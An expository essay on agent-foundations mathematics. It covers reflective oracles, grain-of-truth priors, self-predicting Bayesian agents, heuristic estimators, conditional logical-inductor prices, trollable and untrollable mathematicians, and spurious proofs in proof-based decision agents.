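W(a) can contain other agents that call the same oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads with probability 0.5, and the oracle supplies the randomness. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it.

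This agent puts an action into W directly instead of supposing that it takes the action and asking what follows. It therefore avoids the problem of conditioning on a false statement about its own choice. But someone has to supply W, and the oracle does not check that W describes the consequences correctly.

### What exact soundness costs

No program can compute the oracle's answer probabilities, just as none can compute the assignment P that satisfies the reflection principle. If a program could compute the oracle's probabilities, a second program could use them to work out the oracle's answer about itself and output the opposite.

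Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can print estimates that converge to the oracle's answer probabilities. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved this in 2016 for programs with two possible outputs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to any finite number of outputs.

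They also make the oracle answer queries about programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never halts. The oracle divides the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs and answers as if the probability of 1 were some number from 0.3 to 0.5. For a program that never halts, that number can be anything from 0 to 1. The answers are therefore exact only for programs that halt with probability 1, and the oracle does not solve the halting problem.

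### A prior that covers the reasoner

A Bayesian player in a repeated game can learn to predict the other players if its prior gives positive probability to the strategies they use. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this condition a grain of truth in 1993. It is hard to satisfy when all the players are Bayesian. If the first player's best strategy is missing from the second player's prior, adding it changes the second player's beliefs and may change the second player's best strategy, which may then be missing from the first player's prior. To satisfy the condition, a class of strategies has to contain the best replies to beliefs about that same class.

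The strategies that programs can carry out with a shared reflective oracle form such a class. Wyeth and colleagues prove that it contains every computable strategy and optimal strategies for a Bayesian who is unsure which member of the class each opponent uses. If the players know the repeated game they are in, their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium. If they don't, they can use Thompson sampling, in which a player occasionally samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and acts optimally for it for a while. The probability that each player's strategy is within any given margin of a best reply then tends to 1.

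John Nachbar had earlier seemed to rule out such results by proving that no class of strategies can meet several natural conditions together. One condition is, roughly, that for every randomising strategy, the class contains a deterministic stand-in that only takes actions the original takes with appreciable probability. The oracle class violates this condition because it contains a strategy that, in round t, asks the oracle what program number t would do and does the opposite. No deterministic program can stand in for this strategy, because program number t fails to do so in round t.

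All the players must use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues say is hard to justify. The assumption is more reasonable for a single agent that predicts itself, such as Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI keeps one set of beliefs about its environment and another about its own policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. Catt and colleagues' convergence results assumed that the agent's actual policy is among those it considers. They did not construct a class of policies for which this is true, but the oracle class is one.

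### Predicting actions and observations together

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) combine the two sets of beliefs. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as for its observations and rewards. The agent's predictor, ρ, is a weighted average of these universes. The agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each action and each observation, so its own action can be evidence about the rest of the world.

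Suppose the agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Mutual cooperation earns each player $3 and mutual defection $1, while a lone defector earns $5 and a lone cooperator nothing. The agent considers two universes equally likely. In one, each player independently cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the other with probability 0.1. If the agent cooperates, the probability of the first universe rises to 0.9, and the probability that the copy cooperates becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the agent defects, the probability that the copy cooperates is 0.18. The agent therefore expects $2.46 if it cooperates and $1.72 if it defects, so it cooperates. An agent that did not treat its own action as evidence would give the copy's cooperation probability 0.5 either way. It would expect $1.50 from cooperating and $3 from defecting.

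The main convergence theorem requires ρ to have a grain of truth about the actual universe, υ, meaning that there is a constant C > 0 such that ρ(h) ≥ C · υ(h) for every finite history h of actions and observations. If υ is one of the agent's hypotheses and has prior weight w, the condition holds with C = w. The theorem states that ρ's predictions of the whole future, including the actions of the agent and any other agents, then converge to those of υ with probability 1.

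Results on Bayesian prediction that Meulemans and colleagues cite also bound the total error before convergence. The bound is proportional to log(1/w), where w is the prior weight, so it only doubles if w falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. A logical inductor has no comparable bound on how long its errors last.

But υ includes the agent's own policy, which the agent derives from ρ. Changing the prior changes ρ, so the agent may act differently, and υ may become a universe that the prior doesn't cover. The usual prior for an ideal reasoner is Ray Solomonoff's, which gives positive weight to every universe in a very broad class based on ordinary programs, with more weight on simpler ones. An agent that plans optimally with this prior is not computable in the way the class requires, so its own universe lies outside the class and the theorem does not apply.

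### A predictor whose hypotheses can call it

Meulemans and colleagues solve this problem both with reflective oracles and with a new construction, the reflective universal inductor. The inductor's oracle answers only questions about ρ of the form "given history h, is the probability that the next bit is 1 above p?" ρ is an average over hypotheses, which are programs that can call this oracle. As before, the oracle may answer at random when the probability equals p. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent ρ exists for every suitable prior, but not that it is unique.

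A program that outputs the opposite of each prediction again shows how the construction avoids contradiction. At every step, the program queries the oracle on whether ρ gives the next bit a probability above 0.5 of being 1, and outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If ρ's probability is above 0.5, the program is certain to output 0, and if it is below 0.5, the program is certain to output 1. In both cases ρ's probability is off by more than 0.5, and by the convergence theorem this happens only finitely many times, with probability 1. From some step onward, ρ's probability is therefore exactly 0.5, and the oracle answers at random. By contrast, the probability a logical inductor gives a liar sentence only approaches its threshold.

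This inductor improves on one built from a reflective oracle by leaving out the missing probability of programs that never halt. A reflective oracle can add arbitrary probabilities to the mixture for those programs. The new inductor's drawbacks are that all agents that use it must share one prior, and that a program must fix a limit on its oracle calls before it makes any calls for the next bit. The agents can therefore plan only a finite number of steps ahead, while agents with a reflective oracle can plan over an infinite future.

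### Actions the agent never takes

The convergence theorem covers predictions about what actually happens. To choose well, an agent also needs predictions about actions it will not take, and these have weaker support. Meulemans and colleagues require ρ to give every finite history a positive probability, a condition they call a grain of uncertainty. This ensures that ρ gives a prediction for any action, but the prediction may be inaccurate.

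For example, an agent might believe that pressing a certain button would end all future reward. It never presses the button, so it never gets evidence against this belief. It can still learn to predict perfectly everything it does and sees, including its own refusal to press the button. Meulemans and colleagues call this a subjective equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs and nothing it observes contradicts them. A Bayesian agent has some reason to explore, because information can raise its later rewards, but they note that this is often not enough to overcome a dogmatic belief in a catastrophe.

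An agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead uses ρ to predict its own behaviour after those steps. For its planning to approach the infinite-horizon optimum, we must also assume that value estimates based on these predictions do not become much less accurate after an action the agent would not normally take. Meulemans and colleagues show that mixtures based on Solomonoff's prior violate this assumption. An agent that plans further and further ahead as time passes does not need it.

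### Estimates that arguments revise

The agents in these constructions have access to uncomputable predictions, whereas a mathematician with limited time has to work from whatever arguments she has found. In 2022, Paul Christiano and co-authors proposed that an algorithm, which they called a heuristic estimator, could also work from such arguments. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), from the AI safety group Alignment Research Center, examines how a heuristic estimator should treat its own errors. The estimator, G, takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and outputs an estimate of Y, written G(Y | Π).

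In their example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, the natural estimate for each is 4.5, so the estimate for the sum is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 lowers it back to 90. Once all twenty digits are proved, the estimate is 78, the true value.

Before reading the proof about √101, G should not expect it to move the estimate in a particular direction. Christiano and colleagues call this requirement iterated estimation. For any set of arguments Π and any smaller set Π′ contained in it,

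G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The left side is G's estimate, given the smaller set, of what it would output given the larger one. In the example, G's estimate of its output after the first proof should be 90, although the actual output is 90.5. A logical inductor satisfies a similar rule about its expected later price, but only in the limit.

Iterated estimation alone would not exclude the reasoner who gives φ probability 0.5 and expects its later self to get φ exactly wrong. Christiano and colleagues also propose a condition called error orthogonality, which does:

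G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0,

where X is any expression and Π₁ and Π₂ are contained in Π. It says that none of G's estimates from the same or fewer arguments should help to predict its error about Y. To test that reasoner, let Y be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, let X be Y, let Π₁ be Π, and let Π₂ be empty. If φ is true, the later estimate is 0 and the product is (1 − 0) × 0 = 0. If φ is false, the later estimate is 1 and the product is (0 − 1) × 1 = −1. The estimate of the product is −0.5 instead of 0, so this reasoner violates the condition.

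G should also respect proofs, meaning that if Π contains a proof that Y lies between two numbers, G(Y | Π) should lie between them too. Let Y be a liar expression that equals 1 if G(Y | Π) is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If Π contained a valid proof that Y is 0, G would have to output 0, which would make Y equal to 1. If it contained a valid proof that Y is 1, G would have to output 1, which would make Y equal to 0. So Π cannot contain a valid proof of either. Running G on Π reveals the value of Y, but the record of that run is an argument that is not in Π. Given both Π and that record, G can output the correct value without contradiction, because Y depends only on G's output given Π alone.

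### Obstacles to using the conditions

The conditions may be too easy to satisfy. G could check whether its input has the form G(Y | Π) together with a smaller set Π′, and if so output G(Y | Π′). This satisfies iterated estimation without making any other estimate more reasonable. Christiano and colleagues want the condition to follow from G's general behaviour, as it does for a proof checker. For any particular statement x and purported proof, one can prove "if the checker accepts this proof, then x". If the checker accepts, the purported proof itself establishes x. If it rejects, the record of the check proves that it did, which makes the conditional true. A good checker can verify this proof of the conditional by its ordinary rules, without a special rule for statements about itself. It remains open whether requiring G to respect proofs and to give estimates that add up properly would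 rule out the special-case check.

The conditions also give little help in finding G. Even the simplest equation they imply contains G's own code, so a designer who doesn't yet have that code can't use the equation to work out what G should output for a simple sum.

For these reasons, Christiano and colleagues also tried a condition that compares estimates with true values. It uses a probability distribution over expressions Y and an easily computed quantity X that might help to predict them. An estimator f is X-accurate if the average of (Y − f(Y)) · X over the distribution is 0. When X is always 1, this means that the average error is 0. In general, it means that adding a multiple of X to the estimates cannot reduce the average squared error.

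This version had difficulties with both of their test problems. One was to estimate the average product of several correlated, normally distributed variables. They proved that finding an accurate estimator that is linear in the given predictors is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. The other was to estimate the permanent of a matrix, which is computed like the determinant but without minus signs. They found an accurate estimator by linear regression on three predictors, but it sometimes gives a negative estimate for a matrix of positive numbers, even though its permanent is obviously positive. A more natural estimator avoids this mistake but is not accurate. They concluded that accuracy is unlikely to be the right formal condition.

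### Exact, prior-relative and average soundness

The user who wants to know what a ten-year program will print could get the right answer from a reflective oracle in one call. The user could even ask the oracle about its own reliability, using a test program that picks at random from a list of halting programs that toss no coins, calls the oracle to predict the chosen program's output, runs that program, and outputs 1 if the prediction was right. The test program outputs 1 with probability 1, so when asked whether this probability is above 0.99, the oracle correctly answers 1, meaning yes. A fraudulent device that always answered 1 would give the same answer, so the user learns nothing from it. The only assurance that the oracle is reliable comes from its definition, which no computer can satisfy.

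A self-predicting Bayesian agent is sound only relative to its prior. If the prior covers the actual universe, the agent's predictions become accurate. The agent can't use its own confidence to check whether the prior does, because a Bayesian mixture gives probability 1 to the truth being among its hypotheses even when it isn't. The theory also doesn't limit how much computation goes into a prediction, so it doesn't settle what the user should believe about the ten-year program after one minute.

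Iterated estimation is weaker still. An estimator that output 0 for every expression would satisfy both iterated estimation and error orthogonality, since it would estimate every error as 0. Only further requirements, such as respect for proofs, connect the estimates to the truth. Accuracy connects them directly, but only on average, so like calibration it allows estimates that give the user no information about any particular program. Nobody has found a heuristic estimator that meets all the conditions, though one would suit someone with only a minute and a few arguments to work from.

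## Conditioning on a theory's consistency or inconsistency

A heuristic estimator revises its estimates when someone gives it a new argument. A user may also want a predictor's probabilities under an unproved assumption, such as that PA is consistent, or that it is not. Ordinary probability theory computes these by conditioning, where the probability of φ given ψ is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of ψ. Garrabrant and colleagues apply the same definition to a logical inductor's prices, with one adjustment.

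### Conditional prices

For sentences φ and ψ, the conditional price on day n is

- Pₙ(φ | ψ) = Pₙ(φ ∧ ψ) / Pₙ(ψ) if Pₙ(φ ∧ ψ) < Pₙ(ψ), and
- Pₙ(φ | ψ) = 1 otherwise.

The second line covers a condition with price 0, where the ratio would require dividing by zero. Every sentence then has a conditional price of 1, which matches the rule that anything follows from a contradiction. The line also covers a market whose prices do not yet follow the logic of "and". For example, if the price of φ ∧ ψ were 12 cents and the price of ψ only 1 cent, the ratio would be 1,200%.

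Despite such lapses, conditional prices are as good as unconditional ones in the long run. If a market is a logical inductor over a theory T, its prices conditional on ψ form a logical inductor over T + ψ, the theory T with ψ as an extra axiom. Garrabrant and colleagues call this closure under conditioning. Every general property of logical inductors, including provability induction, therefore holds for the conditional prices, with T + ψ in place of T.

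The proof shows that a trader who exploited the conditional prices could also exploit the original market, using bets that count only if ψ is true. Suppose ψ costs 50 cents and φ ∧ ψ costs 30 cents, so the conditional price of φ is 60 cents. The trader buys one share of φ ∧ ψ for 30 cents and sells 0.6 of a share of ψ for 30 cents. If ψ is false, both holdings are worthless and the trader loses nothing. If ψ is true, the trader owes 60 cents and holds a share that pays $1 if φ is true, just as if it had bought φ for 60 cents. The argument requires that the price of ψ not approach 0, which non-dogmatism ensures in the long run if T does not refute ψ.

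If T refutes ψ, the theorem still holds, but only trivially, because T + ψ is inconsistent and any market counts as a logical inductor over an inconsistent theory.

One can also condition on the first n sentences of an efficient sequence on day n, which gives a logical inductor over T with the whole sequence added. In this way, an inductor that starts with no axioms beyond pure logic can become an inductor over PA. Because PA has infinitely many axioms, all of them together must keep a positive probability. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that they do, a result called uniform non-dogmatism: if a program can list the sentences and they are jointly consistent with T, there is some ε > 0 such that the limiting price of "the first n are all true" is at least ε for every n. Solomonoff's prior lacks this property because the probability it gives to the first n axioms of PA tends to 0, so its conditional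 probabilities may not be well behaved.

### Assuming that PA is consistent

Let PA₁ be PA with the extra axiom Con(PA). The prices conditional on Con(PA) form a logical inductor over PA₁. Yuan notes that conditioning on Con(PA) removes the models in which PA is inconsistent.

The user gains a general statement about PA as a predictor, namely that every program PA proves to run forever does run forever. PA₁ can prove this because a consistent theory is never wrong when it proves that a program runs forever. The statement's conditional price therefore tends to 1.

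The matching statement, "Every program that PA proves to halt does halt", remains open. It implies that PA₁ is consistent. If PA₁ were inconsistent, PA would prove ¬Con(PA), which amounts to proving that the search for a proof of ⊥ halts. By the statement, that search would halt, so PA would be inconsistent, contradicting Con(PA). So if PA₁ proved the statement, it would also prove Con(PA₁), which Gödel's theorem rules out if PA₁ is consistent.

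Conditioning on Con(PA) therefore replaces one open consistency statement with another. Some of the remaining models contain no proof of ⊥ from PA, even a nonstandard one, but do contain a nonstandard proof of ¬Con(PA) from PA, so PA is consistent in those models but PA₁ is not. If PA₁ is sound about halting, the conditional price of Con(PA₁) has a limit strictly between 0 and 1.

A second step works the same way. Let PA₂ be PA₁ with the extra axiom Con(PA₁). Conditioning on Con(PA₁) gives an inductor over PA₂, and PA₂ does not decide Con(PA₂). Suppose the limiting prices in the original market are 0.7 for Con(PA), 0.56 for Con(PA₁) and 0.504 for Con(PA₂). Each of these sentences implies the one before it, so the price of Con(PA₁) given Con(PA) is 0.56/0.7 = 0.8, and the price of Con(PA₂) given Con(PA₁) is 0.504/0.56 = 0.9.

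The theorems constrain the sequence as a whole, though they do not require the second step to be more probable than the first. The limiting prices of Con(PA), Con(PA₁), Con(PA₂) and so on never rise. If the sentences are jointly consistent with PA, uniform non-dogmatism keeps the prices above some positive ε. The ratio of each price to the one before it must then tend to 1, and this ratio is the price of each consistency statement given the previous one. That conditional price approaches 1 without ever reaching it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's cautious agent had no way to assign such partial confidence to a theory whose soundness it could not prove.

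The market can also condition on the whole sequence by adding one more of these sentences each day. This gives an inductor over a theory that contains every Con(PAₙ). A program can list that theory's axioms too, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the theory also can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

### Assuming that PA is inconsistent

If PA is consistent, so is PA + ¬Con(PA), even though the added axiom is false. The prices conditional on ¬Con(PA) therefore form a logical inductor over this unsound theory, with all the usual guarantees. In the table, □φ means that PA proves φ, f is any computable function, and φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … is any efficient sequence of sentences.

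| Claim | Price given ¬Con(PA) |
|---|---|
| □⊥ | tends to 1 |
| □φ, for any sentence φ | tends to 1 |
| On day n, "PA has a proof of ⊥ with f(n) or fewer symbols" | tends to 0 |
| □φ → φ | has the same limit as the price of φ |
| On day n, "if PA proves φₙ with f(n) or fewer symbols, then φₙ" | tends to 1 |

The first claim is the condition itself. The second follows because PA can verify that an inconsistent theory proves every sentence. The market therefore becomes sure that PA both proves and refutes the Riemann hypothesis.

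The third claim is compatible with the first, though they seem to conflict. Adding ¬Con(PA) removes none of the theorems Con(PA, f(n)), so provability induction still applies to them. The market treats it as certain that PA proves a contradiction, and for any computable f, the probability it assigns to every such proof being longer than f(n) approaches 1 as n grows.

The fourth claim is that the conditional market does not give a high price to every instance of the reflection principle, □φ → φ, though anyone who trusts PA would accept them all. Since the market treats □φ as almost certain whatever φ is, □φ → φ is no more credible than φ itself. When φ is "1 + 1 = 3", the price of □φ → φ tends to 0. In models that satisfy ¬Con(PA), the proof of φ may be nonstandard, and a nonstandard proof does not guarantee that its conclusion is true.

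The deductive process still releases the theorems of PA, and the conditional price of each one tends to 1, even though the market rejects the general claim that what PA proves is true. The fifth claim shows that this rejection is narrow. For any length k, PA can check every proof of up to k symbols. If one of them proves φ, then φ is a theorem, and if none does, PA proves that none does. In both cases PA proves "if PA proves φ with k or fewer symbols, then φ", so the market's prices for such statements tend to 1 for any computable schedule of lengths.

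Most predictions about arithmetic look the same under this condition. The conditional market converges to the right answer for every program that terminates. If no efficient method predicts the far digits of π, it also comes to assign each possible digit a probability of about one tenth.

### Coherent beliefs about nonstandard models

The market's prices conditional on ¬Con(PA) describe structures in which a proof of ⊥ exists but its length is greater than every ordinary natural number. Someone who asks what would happen if PA were inconsistent probably has in mind an actual discovery, in which a mathematician publishes a proof of ⊥ a million symbols long, others check it, and they have to decide which axiom to give up. The conditional prices don't describe that case. Suppose a foundation is deciding whether to fund ever longer searches for a contradiction. Even conditional on a contradiction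 existing, the market will eventually price the success of each search near zero.

The foundation could condition on a sentence closer to what it means, such as "PA has a proof of ⊥ with at most a million symbols". But if PA is consistent, PA refutes this sentence. Closure under conditioning then guarantees nothing, and the conditional price is a ratio of two prices that both tend to 0, so it may be sensible or absurd on any given day.

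So if PA is consistent, conditioning on there being a proof of contradiction in PA gives coherent beliefs that fit only nonstandard models. If the condition also limits the proof's length, nothing constrains the beliefs. Coherence shows that some structure satisfies the conditional beliefs, but gives no reason to think this structure resembles what would follow if the condition were true. A user who needs to compare consequences will want another reason to rely on the probabilities.

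### Showing theorems to a Bayesian

The user might instead condition only on the outputs of a reliable theorem prover, which are certainly true. This suggests a simpler design than a market. The predictor starts with one fixed probability distribution over sentences and updates it by Bayes' rule on each theorem the prover shows it. Abram Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* proves that a "troll" who shows such a predictor only true theorems, in a carefully chosen order, can push its probability for many sentences up and down without end.

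The simplest version of the argument, which the post credits mainly to Garrabrant, makes three assumptions about the distribution P:

- A program can compute P.
- P respects "and", "or" and "not".
- P gives no theorem of PA probability 0.

Let x be any sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The troll looks for a theorem t such that P(t | x) ≤ 1/2 and shows the predictor the sentence x → t. That sentence is a theorem because t is one, so the troll is telling the truth.

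Suppose P(x) = 0.5 and P(t | x) = 0.4. Then the probability is 0.2 that x and t are both true, 0.3 that x is true and t is false, and 0.5 that x is false. Learning x → t rules out the case where x is true and t is false, so the probability of x falls to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. In general, the odds of x fall by at least half. The new distribution meets the same assumptions, so the troll can find another theorem and do this again. Ten rounds cut the odds by a factor of more than 1,000. To raise the probability of x, the troll uses the same method on ¬x.

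The reaction to each theorem is reasonable in itself. The Banach–Tarski theorem states that, given the axiom of choice, one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds this incredible may reasonably become less confident in the axiom. But the troll's implication gives the predictor no particular information about x, since t is true whether or not x is. In the example, suppose that P(t | ¬x) is also 0.4. If the troll then showed t itself, the probability of x would return to 0.5. The troll misleads the predictor by showing it only a weak consequence of what the troll knows.

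A suitable t must exist, because assuming that every theorem has probability above 1/2 given x leads to a contradiction. The negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem, so every refutable sentence would have probability below 1/2. A program could then compare P(s | x) with 1/2 for any sentence s, and would answer "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every refutable sentence. No program that always halts can do this. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D that PA proves equivalent to "the program answers 'no' to D". If the program answers "no" to D, PA proves that it does, and therefore proves D, so the answer should have been "yes". If it answers "yes", PA refutes D, so the answer should have been "no".

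### What belief in provability adds

Demski's own version concerns a mathematician who updates on "PA proves t" instead of on t. The mathematician believes that PA's proofs are sound, so gives probability 1 to □φ → φ for every φ, and therefore probability 0 to ¬Con(PA). This is consistent with Löb's theorem because □ refers to proofs in PA, and the mathematician's beliefs go beyond PA. The post models these beliefs with a logic of provability called GLS. A program can decide what follows in GLS, so a computable distribution can be coherent with respect to it, although no computable distribution can be coherent with respect to PA.

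The troll now targets ◊x, the claim that PA does not refute x. It chooses a theorem y for which P(◊y | ◊x) ≤ 1/2 and shows that PA proves x → y. Given this proof, if PA does not refute x, it does not refute y either, so the update eliminates at least half of the probability of ◊x. If PA does refute x, it proves x → y anyway, so the update eliminates none of the probability of ¬◊x. The odds of ◊x therefore fall by at least half.

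Someone who believes PA is sound thinks that whatever PA refutes is false, and therefore that if x is true, PA does not refute it (◊x). The probability of x can then be no higher than that of ◊x, so a troll who lowers the probability of ◊x far enough also lowers that of x. Without the belief in soundness, the argument would show only that the troll controls opinions about what PA refutes.

The trouble comes from combining a computable distribution with Bayesian updates on theorems. Belief in soundness is not required, since the simpler version does not assume it. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, Demski nonetheless comes to doubt that coherence with GLS is a good model of a bounded reasoner, partly because of the trolling result.

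Even if PA eventually refutes a false sentence, the troll can make the predictor almost certain of it before the refutation appears. *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* points out that the troll can do this even if each theorem shifts the odds by less than half. For example, if every theorem multiplied the odds by 0.9, forty-four theorems would be enough to cut them a hundredfold. A theorem prover that generates proofs in an unlucky order could mislead the predictor just as well without a troll, and *All Mathematicians are Trollable* treats this as the main worry.

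Logical inductors avoid this problem because traders who buy low and sell high force the prices to converge, whatever order the deductive process uses. This is compatible with closure under conditioning, in which the market keeps trading as the condition grows. The prices of day n are conditioned on the first n sentences. The closure result would not apply if the prices of day 100 were frozen and then conditioned on more and more theorems.

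### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat found a reasoner that also escapes and only ever updates by Bayes' rule, which Demski presents in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. Its prior is defined by a random process that draws an infinite list of sentences, one at a time, from a distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability. The process rejects any draw that contradicts the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not" alone, and draws again. A program can check for this kind of contradiction with truth tables, whereas no program can check in general whether sentences are consistent with PA. The prior probability of a sentence is the probability that it appears somewhere on the list.

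Eisenstat's predictor differs crucially from an ordinary Bayesian in what it updates on. When the prover shows x → t, the predictor updates on the fact that x → t is, say, the fifth sentence on the list, rather than just on x → t being true. It treats the prover's output as a series of draws from μ, so it accounts for how its evidence was selected as well as what the evidence implies.

This limits how far a troll can move the probability of x. As long as the sentences shown so far do not settle x by truth tables, the next draw is x with probability at least μ(x) and ¬x with probability at least μ(¬x). The probability of x therefore stays between μ(x) and 1 − μ(¬x). If μ(x) is 0.05 and μ(¬x) is 0.02, no sequence of theorems can push the probability below 0.05 or above 0.98 without settling x.

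The probabilities also converge. For any sentence x that the prover never settles and any small margin ε, one can choose a finite set of sentences, including x, that leaves out very little of the total probability, because the probabilities in μ add up to 1. A comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician* gives a sufficient condition, which is that the sentences left out have total probability below μ(x) · ε/2. If μ(x) is 0.01 and ε is 0.02, that total must be below 0.0001. The chance that the imagined draws produce a sentence from outside the set before they settle x is then less than ε/2, or 1% in this case.

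The sentences in the set have only finitely many truth assignments, so after some finite time the prover has ruled out every assignment it will ever rule out. Later theorems can relate x to sentences outside the set, but the predictor assigns high probability to settling x before reaching any of those, so its probability for x can change only slightly. The same limit applies to the troll's new implications x → t, because nearly all of the sentences t lie outside the set.

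The limit depends on which sentences the prover eventually outputs, not on their order. If the prover eventually outputs every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent with respect to PA, even though the prior uses only truth tables.

The predictor then treats Con(PA) much as a logical inductor does. If PA is sound about halting, it proves neither Con(PA) nor ¬Con(PA), so the predictor's probability for Con(PA) always stays between μ(Con(PA)) and 1 − μ(¬Con(PA)). The predictor can still condition on ¬Con(PA), with the same nonstandard results in the limit. It predicts that the prover will eventually output Con(PA) or its negation, but a sound prover for PA never will.

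### How much the prior achieves

The bounds are weak for most sentences. A reader of Abram Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* objects that μ can give only finitely many sentences a probability above any given margin. For example, at most 100 sentences can have a μ above 0.01, so a troll may still be able to swing all the others between 1% and 99%. Because the probabilities converge, the troll can do this only finitely often for each sentence, but the prior gives no useful limit on how often, or on when the swings will end.

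The predictor also does not learn that it is facing a troll. After a thousand theorems chosen to discredit x, it still models the next sentence as an ordinary draw from μ. A better reasoner would notice how the theorems were being selected and discount them. Demski considered this remedy in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* but did not find a good way to model it. His later post *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* describes a further mathematical obstacle for Bayesians who try to account for such selection.

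Convergence also guarantees little about the quality of the probabilities before the proofs arrive, which is where logical inductors do well. *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* still calls logical induction the gold standard, and expresses the hope that simple sampling processes will gain more of its properties. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* takes a step in that direction by adding a second check to the truth tables. This check takes very little computation and lets the prior reject any list of sentences that conflicts with trusting a chosen program. The user therefore builds trust in the program into the prior, and nothing in the prior tests whether the program is trustworthy.

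## The Troll Bridge problem: an action taken as proof of inconsistency

An agent that consults a predictor before acting usually gets a prediction of what will happen if it takes a particular action. When the agent is a program, the condition that it takes that action is mathematically false for every action but one. Conditioning on ¬Con(PA) gave beliefs that were coherent but fitted only nonstandard models. An agent that conditions on its own actions can end up with beliefs of the same kind and then act on them. Eisenstat found the best-known example, which Demski presents under the name Troll Bridge. The problem grew out of attempts to repair a simpler kind of agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities.

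### Agents that search for proofs about their actions

The smallest example is in Slepnev's *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*. Someone asks an agent whether it wants chocolate. Let A be the sentence "the agent says yes" and U the sentence "the agent gets chocolate". The offer is U ↔ A. The agent's rule is A ↔ □(A → U), so it says yes exactly when PA proves that saying yes leads to chocolate. The diagonal lemma guarantees that sentences referring to each other this way exist. PA proves A → U directly from the offer, so the agent says yes and gets the chocolate.

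Now suppose the chocolate goes to those who say no, so that U ↔ ¬A. Then A → U is equivalent to ¬A, and the agent says yes only if PA proves that it says no. This can't happen if PA is consistent, so the agent says no and again gets the chocolate.

With more actions and payoffs, the agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take action a, I get utility u" and takes the action with the highest u. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) gives the agent an oracle that reports whether PA proves a given sentence, so that no search runs forever. In Newcomb's problem, a perfect predictor has put $1,000 in one box, and has put $1,000,000 in a second box only if it predicted that the agent would take the second box alone. The prediction is the output of the agent's own program, so PA proves that taking only the second box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000.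 The agent therefore takes only the second box and gets $1,000,000.

### Taking five dollars instead of ten

Suppose the agent can take either $5 or $10, and gets whatever it takes. It should find proofs that taking the $5 pays 5 and taking the $10 pays 10. But let F be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets 5, and if it takes the $10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose PA proves F.
2. The agent finds the proof, compares 5 with 0, and takes the $5.
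3. It gets 5, so the first half of F is true. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the $10 and a conditional with a false antecedent is true.
4. So if PA proves F, then F is true. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem PA proves F.

The agent therefore finds a proof of F and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this a spurious proof. The proof contains no error and F is true, but F's claim about the $10 holds only because the agent finds the proof and therefore doesn't take the $10. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015) uses "counterpossible" for a supposition that logic rules out, such as that this program takes the $10. An agent has to compare such suppositions, but under ordinary implication anything follows from them.

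For line 2, a proof of F must not only exist, but the agent must find it before any proof that the $10 pays 10, and PA must be able to verify that it does. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, points out that this depends on what the agent knows about the order of its own search. Without some such restriction, the same argument with the roles reversed would show that the agent takes the $10, and PA would prove both conclusions.

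Searching longer for proofs does not reliably help. *Embedded Agency* notes that spurious proofs can be short and don't get much longer when the environment becomes harder to predict. Doubt about the situation doesn't help much either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this choice can make the same mistake when it reasons about the case where it does.

An agent that obeys proofs about itself has a related weakness. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) considers an agent that takes an action whenever it sees a proof that it will. PA can then prove "if PA proves that the agent takes the $5, the agent takes the $5", so by Löb's theorem PA proves that it takes the $5. An adversary could find this proof and show it to the agent. The adversary can't do this for two incompatible actions at once unless PA is inconsistent, but the agent would still be safer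 if it were willing to defy such a proof.

### Playing chicken

Before comparing payoffs, an agent following Vladimir Nesov's chicken rule checks whether PA proves that the agent does not take some action. If so, the agent takes that action at once.

Suppose PA proved that taking the $10 pays 0. PA also proves from the environment's program alone that taking it pays 10, so PA would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. Under the rule, the agent would then take it, and PA would have proved something false. If PA is sound, this never happens, so the agent finds only the correct payoffs and takes the $10 without acting on the rule.

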